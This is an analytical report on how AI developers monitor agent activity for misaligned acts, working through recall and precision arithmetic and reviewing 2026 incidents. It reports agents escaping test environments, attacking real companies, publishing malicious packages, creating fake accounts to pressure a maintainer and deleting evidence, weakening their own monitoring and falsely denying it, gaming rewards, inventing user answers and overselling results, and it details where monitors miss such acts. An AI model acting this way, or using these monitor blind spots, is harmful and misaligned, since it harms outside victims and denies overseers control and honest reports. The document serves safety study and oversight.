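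The April figures give a better estimate of how much a filter helps. Anthropic mixed a day's ordinary traffic with five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people had written misbehaviour for the monitors to find. The fuller monitor's second stage surfaced four of them. If that stage keeps 80% of true flags but only 5% of all flags, a flag that passes it is about 16 times as likely to be real as a flag entering it.

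In the running example, that filter leaves about 125 false flags and 1.6 true ones a week. The staff can now read 40% of the remaining flags, and the chance that they read one particular act rises from 0.4% to about 6%. The filter discards a fifth of the true flags but is still well worth having, because without it the staff would never have reached most of them.

However, with only five transcripts, four successes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. Even at 28%, the filter would help a developer that can read only 50 flags, because it would still discard true flags much less often than false ones. But the average rate doesn't show which acts the developer would miss.

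### What each step can lose

The first monitor misses acts whose signs are faint. In a test, Anthropic's response-only monitor flagged 72% of invented examples of misaligned reasoning. It sometimes missed cases in which the model considered a misaligned action and then decided against it, even when the signs were clear enough that Anthropic would have wanted a flag.

Monitors can also miss acts in long records. On one difficult set of tests, the monitor that reads prompts flagged 87% of the misbehaviour. This fell to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work preceded it, and to 32% when another 200,000 also followed it. Anthropic considers the last test less representative of its own system, which checks a long transcript many times as it grows.

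The second stage discards acts that resemble familiar false alarms or fall outside the harms its designers had in mind. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but neither reached a reader through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasises its list of routes to serious harm. The deletions seem to have been accidents, so they were not misaligned acts in the sense used here, but the filter might have treated a deliberate deletion in much the same way.

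A summary can omit the detail that matters. A reviewer who reads that an agent "cleaned up temporary files" has no reason to open the transcript, even if one of the files was a log that the agent had no permission to touch. Even a reviewer who reads the full record may dismiss a true flag as a false one.

Losses in the later steps are also harder for outsiders to see. GovAI complains that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the whole pipeline to a human. The test with five transcripts partly measures this for one of the two monitors. Anthropic did not run a similar test for the other, and it regularly changes the second-stage filters without checking how this affects recall. So a high flag rate at the first stage may be a poor guide to what reaches the human readers.

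Still, the pipeline found several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means.

An early filter can exclude the incidents a search is meant to find, as happened in the search for models that had broken into real systems. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, which Anthropic had selected with an AI-assisted search for runs that might have had internet access. That selection missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident, so even a careful reading of the selected transcripts could not have found it. Anthropic came across the missing set only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

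### Raising the threshold

Most monitors give each session a suspicion score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the monitor flags it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but lower recall.

Suppose the invented developer raises the threshold enough to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, and this halves recall, to 40%. The monitor now produces 25 false flags and one true flag a week. The staff can read them all, so the chance that they read any particular act is 25% coverage × 40% recall, or 10%. That is 25 times the earlier chance, although the monitor now misses 60% of the acts within its coverage instead of 20%. If the developer raises the threshold further and recall halves again, the chance drops to 5%, and having fewer flags doesn't offset the loss because the staff were already reading all of them.

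When staff can read only a fixed number of sessions, the best threshold is therefore roughly the one that flags as many as they can read. Reading the 50 highest-scoring sessions does the same thing without setting a threshold in advance. Either way, a misaligned session gets read only if it scores about as high as the most suspicious-looking 0.002% of harmless ones, so a monitor that separates typical harmless sessions from typical misaligned ones may still miss it.

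Some harmless work looks very suspicious. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity classifiers over the transcripts of three of the summer's incidents. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when they scored only the model's own actions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. In ordinary use they would have blocked all three incidents. But Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests, because they flag so much of what the model is supposed to do there. In such tests, a high score mostly means that the model is hacking, which leaves open whether it is hacking something it shouldn't.

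A more sensitive monitor can make things worse if the amount of reading stays the same. Early in 2026 Anthropic replaced a monitor that gave its verdict immediately with one that reasoned first. On one test, in which Mythos Preview had carried out a hidden side task, the share flagged rose from 70% to 93%. The new monitor also did better on most of the other tests, and slightly worse on a few. But the share of ordinary internal traffic flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, though some of that rise may come from changes in the traffic.

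If 2.5 million sessions are monitored and people read 50 of the flagged sessions at random, a misaligned act in a monitored session would have about a 0.5% chance of being read, based on the older monitor's figures. With the newer monitor, the chance would be about 0.2%. The newer monitor's higher recall helps only if a later filter removes its extra false alarms or more people read the flags.

### Adding a second monitor

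A second monitor can check the first one's flags. Suppose it has the same 80% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's. If the staff receive only the sessions that both monitors flag, 1.6 true flags and 2.5 false ones remain each week. Precision rises from 0.08% to 39%, and the staff can easily read them all. Any given act now has a 16% chance of being read.

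That result depends heavily on the monitors' errors being independent. If the first monitor flags an agent for deleting a directory, a second monitor given the same record will probably flag it too. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false flags and confirms 90% of the true ones, staff have about 1,250 flags to choose from, and the chance that they review a particular misaligned act rises only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions might do little better than one.

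A second monitor makes different errors from the first if it has different information. That is why it makes sense for Anthropic to pass flags from the response-only monitor to the one that reads prompts. If the user asked for the directory to be deleted, the prompt shows that the flag was a false alarm. A second filter that saw only the response would not have that information.

Developers can also use a second monitor to catch acts the first one misses, and send staff every session that either monitor flags. If the monitors' errors are independent, recall rises from 80% to 96%. But the number of flags doubles to about 5,000, and if staff read 50 of them at random, the chance of catching one particular act falls to 0.24%. Accepting either flag therefore helps a developer whose monitor misses too many acts, but a developer with too few readers is better off requiring both.

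Two kinds of monitor made different errors on the three incidents. Anthropic tested a classifier from Claude Code that judges each action before it runs. It would have stopped the harmful behaviour of Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it mostly failed with an unreleased research model. New offline monitors that read the models' reasoning caught Opus 4.7 and the research model but missed Mythos 5, whose reasoning led them to treat the systems it attacked as simulated. Together, the two kinds of monitor covered all three incidents. Three cases are too few to estimate how often their errors coincide, but they suggest that a monitor of actions and a monitor of reasoning can fail for different reasons.

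### Grouping weak signals

A faint sign may be worthless as a flag on its own but still be useful evidence when there are many like it, even within one session. If a monitor checks each of 200 tool calls separately, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check and independent errors, it will flag about 18% of harmless sessions at least once. If the developer waits for two flags in the same session, fewer than 2% of harmless sessions will reach that threshold.

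Real misbehaviour often draws more than one flag. When Anthropic ran its response-only monitor on models that researchers had trained to misbehave, it almost always flagged several responses in a conversation. However, waiting for a second flag would mean missing an act that is visible in only one step.

The same method can work across sessions. Suppose a model fudges its test results whenever it works on one customer's code. The signs are so faint that the monitor flags only 1% of those sessions, against 0.1% of harmless ones. A reader would learn little from one flag. But if the developer sorts its 2.5 million monitored sessions by customer, into 2,500 groups of 1,000, a harmless group will average one flag and the affected group will average ten.

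Suppose the staff look only at groups with six or more flags. If the errors are independent, the affected group has a 93% chance of reaching that number in any week, and only one or two harmless groups will. The staff would learn that something is odd about that customer's sessions before they could identify any one session as misaligned. Those sessions are a good place to start reading for a developer who wants to know whether the model has a misaligned tendency.

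Anthropic caught attackers with stolen accounts by looking across many requests, which is some practical evidence for the method. The attackers were running campaigns, with many related steps under one account.

Grouping flags doesn't help detect a single act, because one act would raise its group's expected number of flags only from 1 to 1.8, which is well within the usual variation. The developer also has to group by the right category. If the model fudges results in one programming language and the developer groups flags by customer, the extra flags may be spread too thinly to stand out.

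False alarms also cluster. A security company that asks its agents to attack its own test machines will set off the monitor every day for the same innocent reason, so its group will top the list every week. The developer can compare each group's count with its past counts, so that only a rise stands out. But a customer whose agents have misbehaved from the first day will show no rise, so staff will still have to read some sessions from groups with steadily high counts to find out the cause.

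## Telling a misaligned act from a mistake

In the running example, a reader who opens the record of a misaligned act has a 50% chance of recognising it. The record shows what the agent did, but whether the act was misaligned also depends on why the agent did it, and the reasons can differ between two sessions with identical records.

### Misalignment as a property of a computation

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), and if the computation influences the model's output or could do so. Mowshowitz quotes this definition and mostly approves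 of it.

Fully understanding a model's computation might require far better interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, than any that exist. A computation can therefore be misaligned even if no one can observe it. Scheming within a single forward pass (the calculation that produces one token) would count as misaligned because it affects the output.

A human reader can see only the model's output, including any reasoning it wrote down. Suppose an agent deletes other people's work. It could have issued the same command because it confused two folders, which a fully informed person would probably see as an error, or because it knew whose work it was and wanted the space, which the same person would object to.

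One of Anthropic's agents deleted a large number of jobs from a computing cluster. According to ai.rud.is, the company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

The definition also makes carelessness hard to classify. An agent that deletes jobs without checking whose they are may intend no harm, but "clearly objectionable" could cover that too. Anthropic counts recklessness as a form of misalignment, so a reader has to ask what the agent had reason to know and whether it ignored that.

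UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment more behaviourally, as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. This is easier to test, because researchers can run a model many times and count how often it does so. But "reliably" describes a pattern, so this definition doesn't classify a single act either.

### What else could explain the act

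Someone reviewing a model's actions for signs that it is working against its developer will mostly find actions that have other explanations. The table gives four possible explanations for an agent deleting a log.

| Why the agent deleted the log | What kind of session it is | What could help a reader tell |
|---|---|---|
| The user had asked it to clear old logs | Harmless, with a false alarm | The user's request |
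| It confused two folders with similar names | Honest error | Attempts to check, or a prompt admission afterwards |
| The log showed a failed test, and the agent wanted the task to look finished | Task-chasing | A claim of success that the record contradicts |
| The log showed the agent pursuing a hidden goal of its own | Scheming | An act that does nothing for the task |

*Task-chasing* here means misbehaviour aimed at finishing a task or seeming to finish it. *Scheming* means covertly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't share. Both produce misaligned acts, but the early-exposure argument matters mainly as a way to discover scheming, or something equally dangerous, before it does irreversible harm. For that purpose, reviewers have to distinguish such behaviour from task-chasing, as well as from false alarms and honest errors.

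False alarms should be the easiest to rule out, often by checking the user's request. But Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct flags on its training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. Honest errors take more work to identify, because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent could have known. Task-chasing is even harder to distinguish from scheming, because both can involve deliberate deception.

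### How common task-chasing is

Zhang's study for Transluce found severe misbehaviour in about 2% of coding sessions, a figure that depends on a good deal of judgement. The 8,600 sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents, and from Transluce's own work. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, looked for two behaviours. An agent *oversells* if it leaves the user with a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports. It *evades monitoring* if it weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission.

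The judge decided whether each behaviour was present and whether it was severe. It marked a verdict as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would have split about evenly. A severe case had to involve either serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into use, or flagrant conduct, such as reading a failed test and reporting success. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every case marked severe, writing the best argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers read samples and disagreements, and revised the judge's instructions as they went.

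Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In one session, the agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, which returned an empty answer to each. The agent made up all sixteen answers and saved them in a file of the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

The judge's instructions classify that case as severe even without proof of intent, because an agent can honestly misread a test result but has nothing to misread in an empty answer. This is a sensible way to separate error from invention without looking inside the model, but it leaves out the computation that Anthropic's definition is about. Overselling in general was judged by whether the user would be misled, and an agent can mislead someone by accident.

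The percentages have other weaknesses. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules for the agents to break. Many other sessions had no checks to evade, so the rate where checks exist may be higher than 1.9%. The judges had trouble with lies of omission, which show up only when someone compares the agent's report with the whole session. Agents often skipped failing tests, saying the failures were old or unrelated, but seldom checked whether that was true, so most of those cases remained ambiguous. In other cases, the user carried on as if the shortcut was welcome.

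Even so, no plausible correction would bring 1.9% close to one in a million. The motives the agents wrote down were also mostly mundane. Before disabling a check, they often described doing so as "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when they thought the change was small.

Task-chasing can also lead to much worse behavior than skipping tests. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations, but the experiment shows that a strong drive to score well can produce acts that people would take as signs of scheming.

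### How little one act can prove

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an act under one explanation divided by its probability under another. It measures how strongly the act supports the first explanation over the second. Multiplying the prior odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

Suppose that the invented developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model schemes, and a 99% chance that it only chases tasks. A reader finds an agent that has weakened its own monitoring. A model that only chases tasks does this in 2% of sessions. A scheming model chases tasks too, so it also does it in 2% of sessions, and then in one more per million for reasons of its own. The likelihood ratio is

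(0.02 + 0.000001) / 0.02 = 1.00005.

The 1% suspicion rises to 1.00005%. Reading more records would hardly help. Even if staff read every session without error and knew the 2% rate exactly, they would need about 80 billion sessions before the extra acts stood out from chance variation. At 10 million sessions a week, that would take about 150 years.

Running more copies does not solve this problem for the early-exposure argument. With many sessions, it is likely that some scheming act occurs and even that someone reads it. But if the act looks just like the 200,000 cases of task-chasing that week, the reader will reasonably treat it as another of those.

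An act that does nothing for the task is much stronger evidence of misalignment than one that helps complete it. Suppose that a scheming model weakens its monitoring after finishing its work once in a million sessions, and a model that only tries to complete its tasks does so once in 100 million. The act is then 100 times as likely from the scheming model, so a single case raises the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is scheming from 1% to about 50%. Whether the task explains an act therefore matters more than how alarming the act looks.

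In October 2026, OpenAI had to interpret two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, which would make it a form of task-chasing, but said that it had no satisfying explanation.

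The false denial seems more suspicious than the act itself, since a scheming model would have reason to hide what it had done, but task-chasing agents also give false reports, as the overselling figures show. Suppose a scheming model would deny such an act 90% of the time and a task-chasing model 30% of the time. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a 1% probability of scheming to about 3%. That is enough to justify investigating, but far from enough to conclude that the model was scheming. OpenAI was right to leave the question open, because neither the act nor the denial rules out the harmless explanation.

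### The UK test of Mythos 5

A better-documented case is the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test of July 2026, which asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

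In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge of the project into accepting it. The Record reports that when a user of the site publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent removed the evidence, said the code had been included by accident and arranged more fake endorsements. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

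The context offers other explanations for this behaviour, which looks a lot like scheming in isolation. According to Cyber Daily, the exercise had no apparent solution, and the institute thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also assumed that they didn't need to forbid deceiving people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute as accepting that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". The programmer Simon Willison put the responsibility on the testers more bluntly, writing that the institute "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026).

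Mythos 5 also called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, it made a factual mistake, and the deception was no worse than bluffing in a game. In August, UK AISI could not say with certainty when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the innocent explanation by restarting the run from just before the attack and changing the information available to the model. On long tasks, agent software replaces the older history with a summary. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary. They then added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator generated the results of the model's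 actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task it went on attacking, and with all 16 additions it did so in every one of 25 replays. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

This is strong evidence that a simple factual error did not cause the attack. If a mistaken belief had caused it, and the 16 additions had corrected that belief even half the time, the chance of 25 attacks in 25 replays would be 0.5^25, or about one in 33 million.

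The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Any attack after such an instruction is worrying, but the drop from 25 to three suggests that the model was responding to what the task allowed. That fits a model pursuing its task better than one that wants to harm the maintainer for its own sake. However, a scheming model that obeys when disobedience would be obvious could also produce this result.

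Mythos 5's arguments were also odd. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence of a simulation in 90% of its answers, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, even though it had come into use in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

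Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusions depend on whether they would let it continue the task. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and we would expect even an honest but confused reasoner's bad arguments to mostly support the wrong conclusion. It is more persuasive that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which a lack of ability doesn't explain well.

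Anthropic found similar evidence in another incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a different test. Anthropic showed each result from that session, in isolation, to fresh instances of the model, which were much more likely than the original instance to read it as coming from a real system. The model could evidently interpret the results correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

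### How the institute and Anthropic read it

The institute thinks the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning probably served to get its task done, though it finds this hard to analyse. It suspects that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but it lacks the information about Anthropic's training needed to check. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Either description would make the act misaligned under Anthropic's own definition, but neither is evidence that the model was pursuing a hidden goal.

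The behaviour recurred across runs and models. The institute tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The two organisations disagree about that improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One possible explanation is better training, which Anthropic had already suggested in September as the reason for a decline in biased reasoning. The other is that newer models more often realise they are in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The institute says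 it cannot confidently attribute the better behaviour to better alignment.

Good behaviour can be as ambiguous as bad behaviour even without this problem. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered any attacks. But GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning when it held back, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A reader who checked only the outcomes would treat the two models as equally safe.

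### The case against anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, had warned against reading too much into episodes like this. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he concluded that much of the signing had imitated the teachers or followed their prompts.

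Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. They ask for explicit hypotheses, control conditions and more restraint with words that imply a human-like mind. That restraint matters in cases like the worst Mythos 5 run, where the model invented supporters and hid what it had done. It is easy to cast such a model as a villain, but a vivid story doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Testers who set an impossible task and leave internet access on may also be prompting the behaviour, much as Nim's teachers did.

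A charitable reading of one record can be as unreliable as an alarmed one. On 30 July Anthropic said of its own incidents that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

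Replays address much of this criticism because they supply the control conditions that an anecdote lacks. They can also suggest that an act was at least partly a mistake. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked significantly less often. In replays of the incident involving Mythos 5, the model stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it kept going in most replays, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck rather than good judgement.

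The evidence can build up quickly if the replays test the right thing. Suppose that researchers replay a session with the task already complete, so that weakening the monitoring gains the agent nothing. A scheming model would still do it in 20% of replays and a task-chasing one in 1%. If it happens in five of 25 replays, the likelihood ratio is

(0.2/0.01)^5 × (0.8/0.99)^20,

or about 45,000, which would turn a suspicion of 1% into near certainty. The rates are invented, and real researchers would have to defend theirs. The UK replays mostly varied how real the maintainer seemed, so they tell us more about whether Mythos 5 made an honest error than about whether it was scheming.

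A model's written reasoning is of limited help in telling a misaligned act from a mistake. In the UK replays, only 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model, came with any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Reasoning that calls a target fictional, whether the model believes it or just finds it convenient, can also mislead a reader, as it misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Models' answers to questions can mislead too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

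Interpretability has so far done little to help tell a misaligned act from a mistake, though in principle it could examine a model's computation more directly. Anthropic's analysis only "weakly suggested" that some of what Mythos 5 wrote was inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted.

Replays also have a limitation, because the model may notice that it is in one. In 89% of runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the original incident for a similar reason. A model that calls its surroundings simulated is correct in a replay, but Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating its bad behaviour as important evidence. They point out that OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the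 work was real. Their recommendation is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't settle what the model would have done if it had been sure the situation was real.

The institute published its findings almost three months after the test, having run more than 5,500 simulations and read the models' full reasoning, which most outsiders cannot see. The hypothetical developer's staff have fifty records to review each week. They can often tell from a record whether the user asked for a deletion, but to distinguish task-chasing from scheming they would have to pass the few acts that the task doesn't explain to someone with time to replay them. Replaying an act requires the developer to have kept the record, and Anthropic had not kept one for the agent that deleted the jobs.

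## How misaligned acts have come to light

By the end of 2026, enough incidents had become public to compare the early-exposure argument with them. In the incidents below, people noticed before anything catastrophic happened, as the argument predicts. But noticing often took weeks or months, and the first clue seldom came from a monitor reading the AI's work.

All dates in the table are in 2026. An act counts as noticed once some of the developer's staff knew of it, even if they didn't yet understand it.

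| What happened | When | When the developer noticed | Was the activity monitored? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a hacking test | January | August | Generally only a sample, afterwards | Staff gathering stored transcripts for METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview gamed its rewards in training | February | Within about three days of training | Yes | Staff saw odd notes in its work |
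| Three other Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests | From April | 24 July | Generally only a sample, afterwards | A search of stored records |
| OpenAI agents left each other notes and reached the internet | From May | Late May | Unclear | A team saw an agent doing it |
| An OpenAI agent entered closed parts of a Medicare portal | 18 June | By September | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI told the government |
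| OpenAI agents took over an internal server | From 26 June | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | By security tools | A security alert, then an outage |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By security tools only | The victim, and an alert about later activity |
| An Anthropic agent deleted many jobs | February–July | After the deletion | No | Visible damage |
| Anthropic agents declined part of a task | February–July | Three days later | By automated scores | A person reading the agents' notebook |

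The last two rows are borderline cases of misalignment. The deletion was probably a mistake, and agents that write down their refusal aren't really committing sabotage. But both cases show how people find out what agents did when no monitor flagged it.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had identified three incidents by the following day. The earliest was from April, so the evidence had been in its records for up to three months.

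All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the target, so it attacked the real company instead. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

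In another case, Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to do this and a phone number to get the email address, but it tried and failed to find the money for the phone number. It eventually found an email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, and published the package. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

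In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into an application belonging to an unrelated company.

These were among the easier misaligned acts to notice. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, the models wrote out much of their reasoning, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Yet neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed at the time, nor did the two victims Anthropic managed to reach. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but this did not alert Anthropic to what its model had done.

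Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained internet access in them. That total is easy to misread, and Mowshowitz describes it as the number of times the models had unintended access. The three incidents took place in six of the reviewed runs, or about one in 23,500. That is some 43 times the rate in the running example, but it isn't a rate for AI work in general, or even for all hacking tests, since the reviewed set left out the transcripts with the January incident.

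Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of the systems running at the time. The letter also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic had said that neither company knew about the open connection until its review, but someone could still have seen strange traffic and not thought it important.

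### Was the activity sampled at 0.2%?

ai.rud.is claims that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating arose in traffic that its monitor sampled at 0.2%. The sampling itself isn't in doubt, but Anthropic's statement of 31 August about its reviews of evaluations gave no percentage.

The word "all" is too strong. Anthropic's August report, as quoted by The Next Web, attributes the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", which could include OpenAI's disclosure. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the Hugging Face incident had made Anthropic less confident in one of its arguments about misalignment. ai.rud.is itself names the UK AI Security Institute's test as the main reason for the new rating. The 0.2% rate applies to Anthropic's internal traffic, which would not include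 the institute's test or OpenAI's agents. The claim could still be true of the three July cases if Anthropic counted a partner's tests as internal traffic.

Even then, the sampling rate might not explain why nobody noticed. If a monitor had picked 0.2% of whole runs, the chance of picking any of the six would have been 1 − 0.998^6, or 1.2%. But if it had picked 0.2% of individual steps, and each run had 1,000 steps, it would almost certainly have picked part of at least one attack. The failure would then have come later, in the flagging or the reading. In a hacking test, a single step of an attack on a real company can look just like part of the exercise.

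### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents left signs of trouble for about two months before anyone connected them with an attack on another company. The first sign appeared in training on 12 May, when an agent that needed a file it couldn't get left a note asking for it on Artifactory, an internal server from which agents could install software. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own, using the server as a message board.

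According to OpenAI's technical report, by 26 May agents were using a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who dealt with security incidents in early July still did not understand the board's significance.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a scan for open ports on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the Artifactory server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable late on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and blocked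 the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.

A day later, the agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. They had also built a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

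Hugging Face noticed the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system in which a language model sorts through security signals, several of which together revealed the break-in. The company announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, not knowing that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

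On 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI to its agents, which were again attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Making the connection therefore took evidence from both companies. They made it nine days after the first break-in and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May.

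OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but they detected side effects of what the agents were doing, such as a port scan, an outage and odd use of credentials. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may partly reflect hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

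Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "clearly unethical" and that it would not join in. Such a remark would have been easy for a monitor to interpret, but no monitor was reading, so the objections gave OpenAI no additional warning.

OpenAI is also the main source for how it missed these signs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis was therefore not designed to check OpenAI's account of the observation in May, the alert in June or the discovery on 19 July, though that account is unflattering enough to be credible.

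### The Medicare portal

The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* dates the Medicare case to 18 June. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it reportedly got around repeated access blocks and entered closed parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

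The government learned of this from OpenAI in September, at least ten weeks later. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

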